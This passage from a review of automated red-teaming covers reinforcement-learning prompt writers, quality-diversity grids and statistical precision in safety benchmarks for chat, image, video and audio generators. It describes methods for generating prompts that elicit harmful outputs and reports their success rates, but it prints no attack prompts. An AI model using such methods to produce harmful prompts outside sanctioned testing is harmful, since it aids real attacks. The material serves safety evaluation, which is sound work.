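A novelty reward should push a model away from what it has already written, but the network-security example shows that a model can earn the reward by just rephrasing its earlier prompts.

Yun and colleagues instead changed the tested model, periodically training it to refuse the prompts found so far. Each time, they also reset the prompt-writing model to its original state. Prompts on the old topic then received no reward, so the reset model had to find another topic. When the tested model was a small Qwen model, this added about 6 percent to the training time and produced prompts in 6 of 11 hazard categories, whereas the earlier methods had each converged on one category.

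Another test supports the claim that the Active Attacks prompts were more varied. The researchers trained four chat models to refuse prompts from one method, then tested them on prompts from the other. After training on prompts from the novelty-reward method, the models still gave harmful answers to an average of 49 percent of the Active Attacks prompts. After training on Active Attacks prompts, they gave harmful answers to an average of under 1 percent of the novelty-reward prompts.

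Five of the 11 categories were still missing, and one of the six that appeared is doubtful. The published example for "specialized advice" is an ordinary medical question about the standard treatment for tetanus. An automatic classifier assigned the categories, so a team should read a few prompts from each before counting it as covered.

People outside a company can't retrain its video generator this way. They could get a similar effect by no longer rewarding prompts in a category once it has enough successes, although Yun and colleagues didn't test that.

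### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity search sets out in advance how the prompts should vary, as Rainbow Teaming does with its grid of prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with reinforcement learning. Its grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of request. The prompt-writing model is told which cell to target and is rewarded only to the extent that its prompt succeeds and a judge places it in that cell.

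The table shows the share of cells with at least one prompt, for three chat models as targets.

| Source of the prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seed prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Training for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Training on examples, with the cell named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
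| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The method in the second-to-last row may be the most useful for people who build benchmarks. The researchers used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a model on existing prompts, each labelled with its cell, and then asked it for prompts cell by cell. This did at least as well as GFlowNets. Without the cell labels, the same training reached only 60 to 73 percent. A team that writes prompts with an ordinary chatbot could apply the same principle by requesting a fixed number for each combination of harm and setting.

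The full method has an advantage because its training rewarded filling this particular grid, while most of its rivals had other aims. Coverage also includes cells whose best prompt rarely works. On Gemma-2-9B, the average harm score of the stored prompts works out to about 0.62 out of 1. A single prompt is enough to fill a cell, so a model could write 90 percent of its prompts about network security and still fill half the grid with the rest. This may be why training only for success looks so much better here than it did in *Active Attacks*.

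The 11 styles of request would make little sense for video, since many are ways of disguising a question to a chatbot. Kinds of footage, places or languages would be better columns. The choice matters because a grid guarantees variety only along its own rows and columns. If none of them covers the speaker's accent, the grid could be full even though every prompt asks for an American accent.

### Several prompt-writing models

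Wang and colleagues found that using more language models to write the prompts hardly increased variety, even though each model may have its own habits. When they divided the grid among two, four or eight models, coverage was 96, 98 and 98 percent. The total harm score rose from 91 to 100, so the additional models mainly made the prompts more effective.

However, those models were all copies of GPT-2 trained differently, and coverage was already close to its maximum with two models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about combining models from different developers, as Quaye and colleagues did when they used four models to rewrite image prompts. A simple test would be to request 100 prompts from each of four models and 400 from one, then compare the effective number of scenarios in the two sets.

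### What repetition costs in precision

Even completely independent prompts give imprecise results when there are few of them. If $n$ prompts have an unsafe-output rate of $p$, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 40 prompts in a category and a rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. The toxicity results in TTA-Bench appear to use 60 prompts per category, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/60. Stable Audio Open's 96.7 percent for hate and Tango's 95.0 percent therefore differ by a single clip.

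Similar prompts make this worse, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the prompts form clusters of $m$ variants of one scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same cluster. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The prompts then carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 400 prompts in 40 clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives $400/5.5$, or about 73. The margin of error at a rate of 50 percent is 11 points instead of 5.

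Adding more variants hardly helps. With 20 per scenario, the 800 prompts are worth 76 independent ones, and no number of variants can raise that above 80. Adding 40 scenarios with ten variants each would instead double the original figure to 145. At the same correlation, the 27,650 image prompts that Quaye and colleagues produced from 1,000 originals would be worth about 1,900.

Clips generated from the same prompt also form a cluster. The flood example in the first section requested 200 clips from 50 prompts. If the correlation between clips from the same prompt is 0.5, the 200 clips are equivalent to 80 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 27 percent rate is about 10 percentage points rather than 6.

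A team can't know the real correlation until it has the results, but it doesn't need to guess. Tava treated each request and its eight prompts as one unit, drew 2,000 random samples of whole units and measured how much the result varied between samples. The same method would suit Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, which combines inputs from shared scenarios into 11,024 requests. If each scenario appears in ten requests with a correlation of 0.3, the full set gives about as much information as 3,000 independent requests. That is plenty for the overall rates, where the generators are many points apart, but it makes the figures for individual input combinations and harm categories even less reliable.

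### Benchmarks with common ancestors

Repetition also occurs between benchmarks, because teams reuse each other's prompts.

| Benchmark | Existing sets that supplied prompts |
|---|---|
| SafeSora | VidProM |
| T2VSafetyBench | VidProM, and I2P in the NeurIPS version |
| TTA-Bench | I2P, rewritten as sounds |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P, SafeSora, T2VSafetyBench |
| Multi2AV-Safety | I2P, SafeSora, T2VSafetyBench, T2ISafety |

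A prompt that someone typed into a Discord channel could have entered VidProM, then both SafeSora and T2VSafetyBench, and finally Multi2AV-Safety as a picture with a spoken sentence. Rewriting changes the wording at each stage, but the scenario probably stays the same.

When two benchmarks share prompts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each benchmark has a 20 percent chance of ranking two generators wrongly because of an unlucky choice of prompts. If their prompts are chosen independently, both will be wrong only 4 percent of the time, so agreement is strong evidence. If the second benchmark reuses all of the first one's prompts, both will be wrong 20 percent of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes.

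The overlap matters least in TTA-Bench, a test of sound generators for which Wang and colleagues changed the I2P prompts so much that little of the original scenes remained. Multi2AV-Safety took seeds from the older benchmarks only for its explicit requests, which make up 59 percent of the total. The rest come from published attack methods.

When benchmarks share prompts, leakage from one can also affect results on the others. A developer who tunes an input filter on I2P, which has been public since 2022, may do better on later benchmarks that reuse its prompts, even without having seen those benchmarks. GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote or rewrote prompts for T2VSafetyBench, SafeGen-Bench and T2I-RiskyPrompt, so the same kinds of scenes may recur across these sets even where they have no prompts in common.

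Publishing the origin of every prompt would make this much easier to check, because anyone could then calculate the rates separately for inherited and new prompts. If a generator ranks first on both, its result on the new prompts confirms its result on the inherited ones.
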